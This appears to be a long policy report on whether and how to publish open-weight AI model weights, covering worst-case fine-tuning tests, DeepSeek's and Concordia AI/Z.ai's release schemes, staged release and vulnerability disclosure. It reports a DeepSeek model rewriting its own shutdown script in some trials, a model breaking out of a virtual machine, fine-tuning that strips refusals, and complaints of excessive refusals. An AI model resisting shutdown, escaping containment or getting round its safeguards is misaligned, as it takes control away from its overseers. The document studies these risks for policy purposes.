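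The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) to see whether it would go beyond what the public could already download. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 to see whether it was dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its internal safety rules at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. An altered gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore also be below High.

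Removing the refusals was easy, as the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and the model did as well as before on general tests. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the others. It generally scored higher than the other open-weight models, though often by margins too small to matter. It did clearly better than them on questions about failed laboratory procedures, which biologists had written from protocols not available online. Unaltered gpt-oss also beat those models on that test, so the release would have brought the advantage whether or not anyone misused the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests, and the altered model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols.

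The training for hacking barely improved gpt-oss's results. The model had never refused a request in these tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model failed every task unless the team gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools or abandoning promising ideas too early, which have little to do with security. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of software on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

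OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public without significantly advancing them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The hacking results are no longer a good guide to open-weight models in general, because a year later Kimi K3 completed more than half the steps of a simulated network attack.

### What a worst-case test can miss

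The team compared a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse with other open-weight models as their developers had released them, so the gap between them was probably smaller than it appeared. Overstating the gap makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, so it would not undermine a finding that the model adds little risk.

For the absolute question, the danger is underestimating gpt-oss itself, and the test had several gaps that could have led to this. The training sets were fairly small and the tools simple. More important, the team did not try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as a patient attacker might. They did check whether the filtering had worked. Gpt-oss was trained on about half as much text from several biology datasets as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, yet it was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the text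 on a subject evidently has much less effect than removing it, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments did.

Most of the test questions were also harmless stand-ins for the real task. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment may be more useful to someone building a weapon, but nobody knows how much more useful a model becomes with each point it gains on the test. The team listed ease of fine-tuning among the things the scores don't measure.

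Another problem with using o3 as the reference is that OpenAI offered it only as a hosted service. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody oversees what they do with it. On that view, a developer would want an open-weight model to be more than just below a level that suits hosted models before publishing it. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be, and Tse and colleagues give no number.

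Finally, a worst-case test uses the best methods available at the time. Fine-tuning methods and tools improve after release while the weights stay the same, so the "worst case" is only the worst that the developer could achieve before release.

### Inkling

On 31 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, described a broader assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own safety tests, commissioned outside ones and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. The internal tests covered weapons, hacking and ordinary harmful requests. They also included harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages, paired with innocent prompts that looked similar.

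Four organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that it would scheme, sabotage work or notice it was being tested. Handshake AI's work is valuable because most vulnerable users will use the model without modifying it, so its trained behaviour will still protect them.

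Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also noted that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals if it makes an existing harmful ability easier to use, a possibility that OpenAI's test had left open. The company therefore considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might do this. Open image models have added risk in this way. People could already fake abusive pictures, and the models mainly removed the need for skill.

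In its internal tests, the company found Inkling in line with other open-weight models. This is reassuring only if those models were safe enough to publish. If their developers were careless, a new model could match them and still be too dangerous to release.

### How small increases add up

Comparing each new model with the last one can also let risk rise a long way without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the best open-weight model has some level of dangerous ability *L*, and each new release exceeds the previous best by 5%. After ten releases the level is

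*L* × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 *L*.

In this illustrative example, each developer could truthfully report a small increase, but the ten releases together would have raised the level by 63%. A developer that proposed a 63% increase in a single release would face much harder questions. Since the ten releases may come from ten companies, no single company has to feel responsible for the total.

OpenAI's team saw this problem in their own reasoning. They cautioned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or worse even if no single release was a clear step up, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should be willing to release.

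One remedy is to compare every release with the open models available on a fixed date. If developers allowed a total rise of 20% over that baseline, the first three releases in the example would stay within the limit, with a rise of about 16%, and the fourth would exceed it, at nearly 22%. But a test score is a poor measure of harm. Gains of 5% may make no difference for years, until one of them lets a novice complete the one step that novices had always failed. A fixed limit is therefore useful only if it describes something harmful that a person could do with the model, such as breaking into a well-defended network without expert help.

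A permanent baseline would also fail to reflect improvements in defence. If software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, publishing that model adds less risk than it would have before the fixes. Thinking Machines Lab uses this argument to support reconsidering models that a developer has held back.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published a summary of its rules for deciding such cases. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks the company considers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control of AI systems. DeepSeek rates each unreleased model separately for each risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still receive a high risk rating for cyberattacks.

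A model at level L1 is weaker in the relevant area than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment. At L2, the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to red lines, meaning outcomes the company considers unacceptable, and take measures to reduce the risk. Its ethics committee must also approve the release. At L3, the model matches or beats the leading closed models, and DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it can document a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines.

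If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The previous section gives reason to doubt that a developer can reliably remove dangerous abilities after training.

DeepSeek must make a separate decision before publishing a model's weights, even if it has already approved the model for its website or API (Exame, 2026). Its evaluators must also test every candidate for publication without the hosted version's filters, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). Such filters can make a large difference. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safeguards and 12%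 with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Testing without filters is still a weaker check than OpenAI's because the model keeps its refusal training. Unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes its candidate models for misuse, its tests will measure what a casual user can get from a downloaded model and may miss capabilities that a skilled attacker could draw out.

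The levels address part of the ratchet. A correctly rated L1 model cannot raise the level of the best open-weight model in that area, and any model that could do so requires a closer look. But the line between L2 and L3 depends on the closed models, so when those improve, a model with the same ability drops from L3 to L2 without becoming less dangerous. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones, DeepSeek will rarely have an L3 model to publish. Most difficult cases should therefore fall in L2, where the outcome depends on the company's red lines and how strictly it applies them.

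### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a more general scheme in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer offers it in stages, to approved users or as a hosted service. A red-zone model stays private until the developer has evaluated it again.

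Tse and colleagues base the zones on a judgement about likely harm, whereas DeepSeek's levels begin with a ranking. The judgement covers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could extract from it, and how well society could withstand the result. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society could withstand, so whether the same model is acceptable could change from year to year.

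This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to a public download. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A hospital network with few security staff receives the same model as a large bank. A cautious developer would have to judge by the less prepared of the two, and might then publish very little.

The two schemes compare as follows.

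| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rating | Ability in each risk area, relative to the best open and closed models | Likely harm, given the setting, the possible misusers, the model's abilities and society's defences |
| Lowest rating | L1: publish after ordinary safety assessment | Green: publish in full, if altered copies would also be acceptable |
| Middle rating | L2: publish after red-line analysis, precautions and committee approval | Yellow: staged, restricted or hosted access |
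| Highest rating | L3: keep the weights private unless a documented safety margin exists | Red: suspend the release |
| Status | One company's internal policy | Guidance that any developer may adopt |

The schemes could treat the same model differently. Suppose a model is slightly better at biology than any open-weight rival, well behind the closed models, and showing early warning signs of danger. DeepSeek could publish its weights to everyone after the L2 checks. Tse and colleagues would put it in the yellow zone and have the developer choose a narrower form of access. Z.ai limited access in a similar way when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing the weights.

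A model slightly weaker than a dangerous open-weight rival raises the opposite problem. DeepSeek would rate it L1 and allow its release. Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, the developer would have to ask whether the altered copies that would follow release are acceptable, and the answer need not depend on what rivals have done. But Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, so they might reach the same decision.

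They are clearer than DeepSeek about testing. They consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before publication and want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model's training, tools or release plan.

DeepSeek tests for loss of control before publishing a model's weights, but Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it.

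### Who makes the decision

In all these cases, the company that wants to publish the model decides whether it may. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members. They come from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, Yicai Global reports, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. Employees from so many departments may notice different problems, but all of them depend on DeepSeek's success.

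ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has also promised to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases, and to state in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish. According to the same report, the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full analysis of a top-level model's safety margin. Outsiders could therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin without learning how large it was or how the company measured it.

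They can check an L1 rating more easily, though these are the cases that matter least. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, anyone can run it alongside the best open-weight rival and see whether it is weaker.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab involved outsiders more before release, but kept the final decision. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for models that surpass the best closed ones. One of the two organisations behind that recommendation publishes its own models, so it helped write a standard that others may use to judge it.

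None of this binds the companies. DeepSeek describes its policy as an internal framework, and Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review it at least once a year. DeepSeek can tighten or loosen the rules at each review. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A public promise at least makes a reversal visible. If DeepSeek publishes a leading model without the statement it promised, customers and regulators can cite the broken promise.

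DeepSeek has adopted a policy, but Exame notes that the company did not announce the closure of any particular model, so there is no sign yet that the policy has changed a release.

### Withholding the weights

Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but when it launched its flagship Qwen3-Max in September 2025, it offered the model only as a hosted service. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and had an obvious commercial reason to sell access, so the decision is weak evidence that it was concerned about misuse.

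Alibaba kept deployment control over that model whatever its motive, but a company's motive matters more for whether it publishes the weights later. A company that withholds weights to protect its revenue may publish them once customers have moved to a newer model, even if the old one is still dangerous. It may also keep a harmless model private for as long as people will pay for it. A company concerned about misuse would need to explain what had to change before it would publish, and then test for that change.

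Many people in the industry think that withholding weights is pointless because a rival will publish something similar. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems. If one of them withholds a model, people who want to misuse it can use another developer's instead. In the earlier formula, substitution (*s*) is close to 1, so withholding prevents almost no harm, while honest users lose a model they could have run on their own machines.

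Simple arithmetic makes the argument look stronger still. Suppose seven developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all seven do so is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

Even among mostly cautious companies, then, the public would probably get the ability from someone. Adding more developers makes that outcome more likely.

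By the same arithmetic, if a shared norm raised each developer's chance of withholding from 80% to 95%, the chance that all seven would withhold would rise from 21% to about 70%. Developers also don't decide independently. They read one another's policies, hire one another's staff and answer to some of the same governments. DeepSeek's policy, quoted in Exame, says that the question is rarely whether to release a model but through which channel and on what conditions. Tse and colleagues had written almost the same thing the month before. DeepSeek also drew on the red lines in an earlier framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, according to ChinaTechNews. This suggests that published standards can influence other companies' rules, although a company gives up much less by adopting a phrase than by withholding a model.

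Withholding a model's weights can help even if another developer eventually publishes a comparable model. If the next developer needs four months to match the withheld model, defenders gain four months to prepare. When only one company waits, the benefit ends as soon as a rival publishes. If every developer waited four months, each new open-weight model would arrive four months later, and defenders would keep that advantage for as long as the practice lasted.

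Withholding a model's weights is therefore most useful when the model is clearly ahead of its open-weight rivals. Withholding the fifth-best model in some area does little for safety. DeepSeek's levels reflect this by becoming stricter as a model passes its open-weight rivals.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of delay also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which Epoch AI put at six months to a year. During that time, people can use a new ability only through the company that hosts it, unless someone steals the weights.

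An average like this hides differences between subjects. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, only four months after o3's release in April 2025. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found a wider gap in hacking, where Kimi K3 completed about 60% as many steps of a simulated attack as the best American models. That gap is hard to convert into months because the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

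When a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, its lead over the next open-weight developer matters more than how far it trails the closed models. A model might be nine months behind the best closed system but only three weeks ahead of its nearest open-weight rival. Withholding it would then delay the release of comparable open weights by about three weeks, unless the rival also waited.

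The gap between open-weight and closed models can also shrink because closed developers slow down. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If open-weight developers continue at their usual pace during such pauses, they will catch up, and more of DeepSeek's models may reach L3. DeepSeek would then have to give up much more than it does now to honor its commitment to keep L3 weights private.

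### China's draft export rules

Either voluntary restraint or concern about regulation could explain the changes at Chinese companies. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI tools for cyberattacks, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. A developer that lets anyone in the world download its weights would have good reason to worry about such controls, particularly if the final rules treated a public download as an export.

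The draft fits some of the recent changes well. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities, which the government proposed to control. The draft would also help explain why Tencent described filtering for hacking, since a company acting only on the research would probably have started with biology.

It explains DeepSeek's policy less well. Three of the company's four areas of risk are not about cyberattacks, and a rule on hacking tools would not require a committee to assess manipulation or biological weapons. DeepSeek may still have hoped to persuade officials that it could manage its own releases. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had found that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models and was not guaranteed to continue. A company that depends on such support has reason to act before the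 government orders it to.

Some developers adopted similar practices without this pressure. OpenAI ran its worst-case test more than a year before the Chinese draft appeared, and Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling several months before the draft. Moonshot attributed its filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro's unplanned gains in hacking. Concerns about reputation, misuse and regulation could each have led these companies to similar decisions, and a company may not know exactly how much each concern mattered.

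The order of events isn't enough to distinguish these motives, because a company may start work on a model or policy long before announcing it. If the government narrows or abandons its rules before finalizing them and Chinese developers keep filtering their models, their restraint will look more voluntary than it does now.

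## Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about publishing a model's weights can widen access in steps. Publishing the full model's weights can't be reversed, so the earlier steps give the developer a chance to learn something while it can still change its mind.

People use the term "staged release" loosely. According to *Staged release*, an online post written to define the term, OpenAI used it in 2019 to mean publishing weaker versions of a model before the strongest one. Developers of hosted models now use it for almost any limited initial release, such as admitting only a few customers or leaving out fine-tuning at first. Developers can learn very little from some of these arrangements about what will happen once the weights are public.

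### Smaller models, fewer users, hosted access

When a developer stages a release by size, it publishes the weights of a small version and sees what people do with them before it publishes a larger one. This gives a realistic picture of tampering, because outsiders can fine-tune the small version, strip out its refusals and share the result, as they will be able to do with the large one. But the small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous.

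A model's size is also an unreliable guide to its ability. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to additional training of that base model. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Two months of experience with GLM-5.2 would have given little warning of this increase.

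A developer can instead start with a small group of trusted users. Specialists notice things that most customers wouldn't. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security policy, reports that Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, got early access to OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6-Cyber. He told the model to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to keep risky software away from the real one. It broke out three times in about 12 hours of work. Anyone who relies on virtual machines to contain AI agents would want to know this before criminals have a similar model.

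Trusted testers are less useful for predicting what everyone else will do, because the developer picks them for honesty and skill. If they receive the weights and not just hosted access, any of them can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

Finally, a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later. While hosting it, the developer sees many real requests, including clumsy attempts at misuse, and can correct the model before releasing the weights. But customers can't edit the weights during this stage, so the developer learns little about what a determined attacker could do with them. Thinking Machines Lab lists hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate option. Customers train the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect their data and stop the training.

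These forms can overlap. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, sold hosted access and then published the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August, one day before the full model. Nobody could have learned much from the smaller weights in a day, but Z.ai had probably learned more from an earlier trial. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had already tried Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.

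### What has to happen between stages

Any delay has some value because it postpones harm. A delay can also prevent harm, but only if someone uses the time. The developer might find and fix a fault, or defenders might learn what is coming and prepare. Prevention also requires that the people who would misuse the model don't already have an equally good one and don't get this one during the earlier stages.

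That last condition is awkward, because defenders learn most by working with the model. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that widening access also increases the number of people who can misuse the model. Its answer is to widen access only when the evidence supports it, but quickly enough that what defenders learn still applies. A year of preparing for one model may help little if much stronger ones appear in the meantime.

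*Staged release* questions whether staging adds much when each new model is only a small improvement. The post suggests that staging would be unnecessary if a developer tested its models well, left a margin for error and monitored their use, though its author doubted that any company did all of this well. The argument concerns hosted models. A developer that plans to publish weights has a stronger reason to stage the release, because its monitoring will stop once the weights are out and its earlier tests may have missed something.

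### GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It therefore released the weights in stages over nine months in 2019. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Staged release*, the company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

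The May release also included a collection of text written by all four versions. Researchers could use it to study the models' biases and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text. They could start building a detector for the largest model's writing about six months before OpenAI let anyone download that model. Releasing the text gave defenders useful data without giving attackers the model, and developers could do the same whenever a model's output is less dangerous than the model itself. This would work badly for a model that writes attacks on software, because the published text would itself contain attacks.

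OpenAI monitored public online forums during those months. By November it had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text and found that the full model did only slightly better than the 774-million-parameter version. This result, available before the full model's release, suggested that releasing it would add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

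OpenAI didn't fully control the timetable. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

The lack of observed misuse doesn't show that staging worked. A search of public forums would miss a government or a careful criminal group, and nothing marks spam as written by GPT-2. The model may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case releasing it all at once would have done no more harm. The replication is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI's caution prevented misuse. For more than two months the public could download a model of the same size, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. However, fewer people knew about the replication, and two months is a short time for a new kind of abuse to appear.

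The evidence shows that OpenAI staged the release and that it and others learned things during it. To find out whether staging reduced harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four versions in February 2019.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios describes a tiered programme that gave only selected security partners access in controlled environments.

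The model was less restricted than this suggests. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), published the same day, reports that people could already use it through Z.ai's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month. The framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI describes giving partners access first, then broadening access, then releasing the weights, so partners may have had the model before the announcement. Either way, an attacker could pay to use GLM-5.3 from the first day. The delay only prevented them from altering the model and using it out of Z.ai's sight.

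On 25 August, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the model's weights that Friday, and the company did so on 28 August. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights after their release.

It is unclear what Z.ai changed in those two weeks. Tse and colleagues write that it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations for release. Their source is a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August, at the start of the two weeks, so it is evidence of what the company planned but not of what it completed. They give no results, and their account is not fully independent, because Z.ai helped write the framework that presents its release as an example.

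The model card doesn't describe the hardening either. It lists the same scores for GLM-5.3 that Z.ai announced on 14 August, which are 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find known flaws in software, and 54.4 on ExploitBench. Either the hardening did not change the model's hacking ability or Z.ai did not repeat the tests afterwards. If the company mainly taught the model to refuse more requests, anyone with the weights can undo that for little money.

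On the model's Hugging Face page, a user complained that the released version refused so much that it was sometimes impossible to get anything done (GrizzlyBear5678, *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*). The complaint is anecdotal evidence of refusals, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai added them during the delay or much earlier. Cornelißen concluded the day after the release that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved.

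A thorough outside test would have been hard to finish before the weights came out. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. If evaluators had received GLM-5.3 on 14 August and worked at the same pace, they would have finished on 5 September, about a week after the weights came out. To finish in time, they would have needed access before the public announcement, or Z.ai would have had to wait longer to release the weights.

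### The flaws Z.ai reported

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of security flaws that its models had helped find. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the totals at launch were 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, after experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. The company had publicly disclosed 53 of them. It kept the other 2,383 under embargo, withholding the details while it notified the projects. Axios reports that some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

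These are Z.ai's own figures, and accounts of them differ. SiliconANGLE credits GLM-5.3 with the discoveries, while Axios credits the company's GLM models in general. Axios says that more than 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity, but My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high. My Big Plunge also says that Z.ai carried out the tests with security teams in China, so the models didn't work alone.

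The campaign is the strongest argument for the delay. If a project fixes a flaw before the weights come out, the public model can't help anyone exploit that flaw in an up-to-date copy of the software. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project and approve changes to it. Maintainers who take up the offer get a list of likely bugs without needing the weights or expensive hardware.

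But Z.ai's partners had reported only the flaws they found. Someone who later uses the same model on different software, or runs it longer on the same software, will find others. Defenders therefore learn from the campaign only part of what attackers will be able to do to them with the public model.

### How many flaws two weeks can fix

Suppose that maintainers fix half of the reported flaws every *T* days. After *T* days half remain, after 2*T* days a quarter remain, and after *d* days the share that remains is 2^(−*d*/*T*). If a developer reports all the flaws at the start of a delay of *d* days, then

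share fixed before release = 1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*).

During a 14-day delay, maintainers who need 14 days to fix half the flaws would fix 50% of them, while maintainers who need 60 days would fix only 15%. At the slower rate, they would fix about 355 of Z.ai's 2,383 embargoed flaws before the weights came out and leave about 2,030 open. These figures are illustrative, since Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws earlier and some may already have had fixes.

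Data from Anthropic suggest that even 60 days may be optimistic. Through Project Glasswing, the company tells open-source projects about flaws its models have found. *Policy Pulse* reports that, as of 26 August 2026, the company had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities in 392 projects, and 421 of those vulnerabilities (18%) were known to have a fix.

Those totals don't include how much time maintainers had to work on each flaw. If maintainers had had every report for 30 days, an 18% share would imply that *T* is about 100 days. At 60 days, *T* would be about 200 days. The estimate is rough because Anthropic sent its reports at different times and may not know about every repair. The following table applies the formula to a range of values.

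| Days to fix half the flaws | Fixed after a 14-day delay | Fixed after 90 days | Fixed after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50% | 99% | Nearly all |
| 60 | 15% | 65% | 88% |
| 100 | 9% | 46% | 71% |
| 200 | 5% | 27% | 46% |

Two weeks is short by the standards of security work. In April 2026, people on a mailing list for open-source security discussed how AI was changing the way they handle reports. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that these projects already set a maximum embargo of 90 days. Under that rule, a project that heard from Z.ai on 14 August could have kept a flaw secret until 12 November, 76 days after the weights became public. In the same discussion, Dahlman (2026) gave a limit of 14 days for flaws reported to such lists. Z.ai's delay was the same length, but projects can meet a 14-day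 deadline more easily for an occasional report than for hundreds at once.

Stanley also wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that maintainers fix the same share of flaws however many they receive. A small team that can fix two flaws a week will fix four in two weeks, which is 40% of ten reports but only 4% of a hundred. Z.ai and Anthropic were both reporting thousands of flaws that summer, and some maintainers may have had to handle reports from both companies.

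### From a fix to a safer computer

A flaw stays open on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Suppose it takes *T* days for maintainers to fix half the flaws, and another *T* days for half of the users to install each fix once it exists. The average share of installations that are safe from a reported flaw after *d* days is then

1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*) × (1 + (*d*/*T*) × ln 2),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With *T* and *d* both at 14 days, the result is 15%, compared with 50% when installation is instant. If maintainers need 60 days to fix half the flaws and users need 14 days to install half the fixes, only about 4% of installations are safe when a 14-day delay ends.

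Dinaburg's experiment shows how fixes can fail to reach users. One of the model's escapes used a component that the Debian operating system still shipped in a vulnerable version. Another used a bug that programmers had already fixed in the Linux kernel's main code. The fix never reached Debian's version because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem.

Even a quick official response can take two weeks at this stage. On 31 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added two flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program, to its list of flaws attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 14 September to install a fix that already existed. PaperCut had written its first emergency patch within a day of announcing the flaws, then replaced it with a stronger one the same day after outside researchers examined it. If a developer hurries hundreds of maintainers, some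 of their fixes may need replacing too.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. In one of Dinaburg's tests, the model wrote a working attack for a flaw that had been public for a few weeks but had no published attack. If a developer's reports lead to hundreds of fixes just before it releases the weights, people who install updates late could be worse off than before. It might be safer to start the waiting period when fixes become available rather than when the developer sends its reports.

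The outlook may be less gloomy than the formula implies, because the formula counts all flaws equally. Some flaws are in software that few people use, many are hard to exploit, and a single flaw in the Linux kernel can matter more than a hundred in obscure projects. Maintainers don't fix flaws in random order, and if they start with the most dangerous ones, fixing 15% could prevent much more than 15% of the harm.

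It also assumes that attackers don't know about the flaws while the model is held back. In the mailing-list discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat anything found with a language model as already public, since others who ask similar questions will get similar answers. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, agreed. If they are right, the embargo hides little from an attacker who has a comparable model. GLM-5.2 was already public and scored 77.2% on CyberGym, so its users could probably have found many of the same flaws. Delaying GLM-5.3 would then help mainly with flaws that only the newer model could find or turn into working attacks.

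### Access for defenders without publishing the weights

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by April 2026. It kept the weights and restricted access, and it reports flaws to open-source projects through Project Glasswing. Only 18% of the disclosed flaws were known to be fixed by late August, but Anthropic could keep restricting access for as long as it liked. Z.ai could not do this with GLM-5.3 after 28 August, however many of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

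Withholding a model's weights doesn't help people fix software flaws faster. Anthropic says the disclosed flaws are only a subset of what its models have found, because people have to review each finding, which is the slowest step. An extra month of restricted access helps only if reviewers and maintainers have the capacity to use it.

Defenders' head start can also end before the developer is ready. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities in tests by the security company Semgrep. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so on that measure defenders had about two months before the public could download something comparable. Closed models kept their lead in exploiting flaws for longer. In Z.ai's August tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, while the best closed model in the comparison scored 78.0.

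Restricted access also leaves many defenders out. A company like Anthropic can vet large software firms more easily than thousands of volunteers who each maintain a small program. Cornelißen mentions a commercial AI model that refused to analyse a flaw in a maintainer's own software. Such a maintainer might prefer Z.ai's approach, since nobody can withdraw or block a model that runs on one's own machine. But even the most compressed form of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so a volunteer would probably need a hosted copy anyway.

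Running the model on maintainers' code for them is a reasonable compromise, because the developer can share the results without sharing the model. It can do this before or after it publishes the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's precautions as temporary, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai could have run the same free scans for six months and then published the weights.

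### What hosted access can't reveal

A hosted stage may give a developer false confidence. Customers use the model with its refusals in place, perhaps behind filters, and the developer sees what they manage to make it produce. Tse and colleagues point out that tests of this kind, which only send a model inputs and examine its outputs, can only give a lower bound on its worst behaviour. CAISI found that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards.

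Hosted fine-tuning fills part of this gap. Outside testers could train the model for misuse on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the data and delete the result. These testers still couldn't try everything that someone with the model file could, such as editing particular weights by hand. Opening the service to all customers has its own risk. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning services have let users override safeguards even on hosted models.

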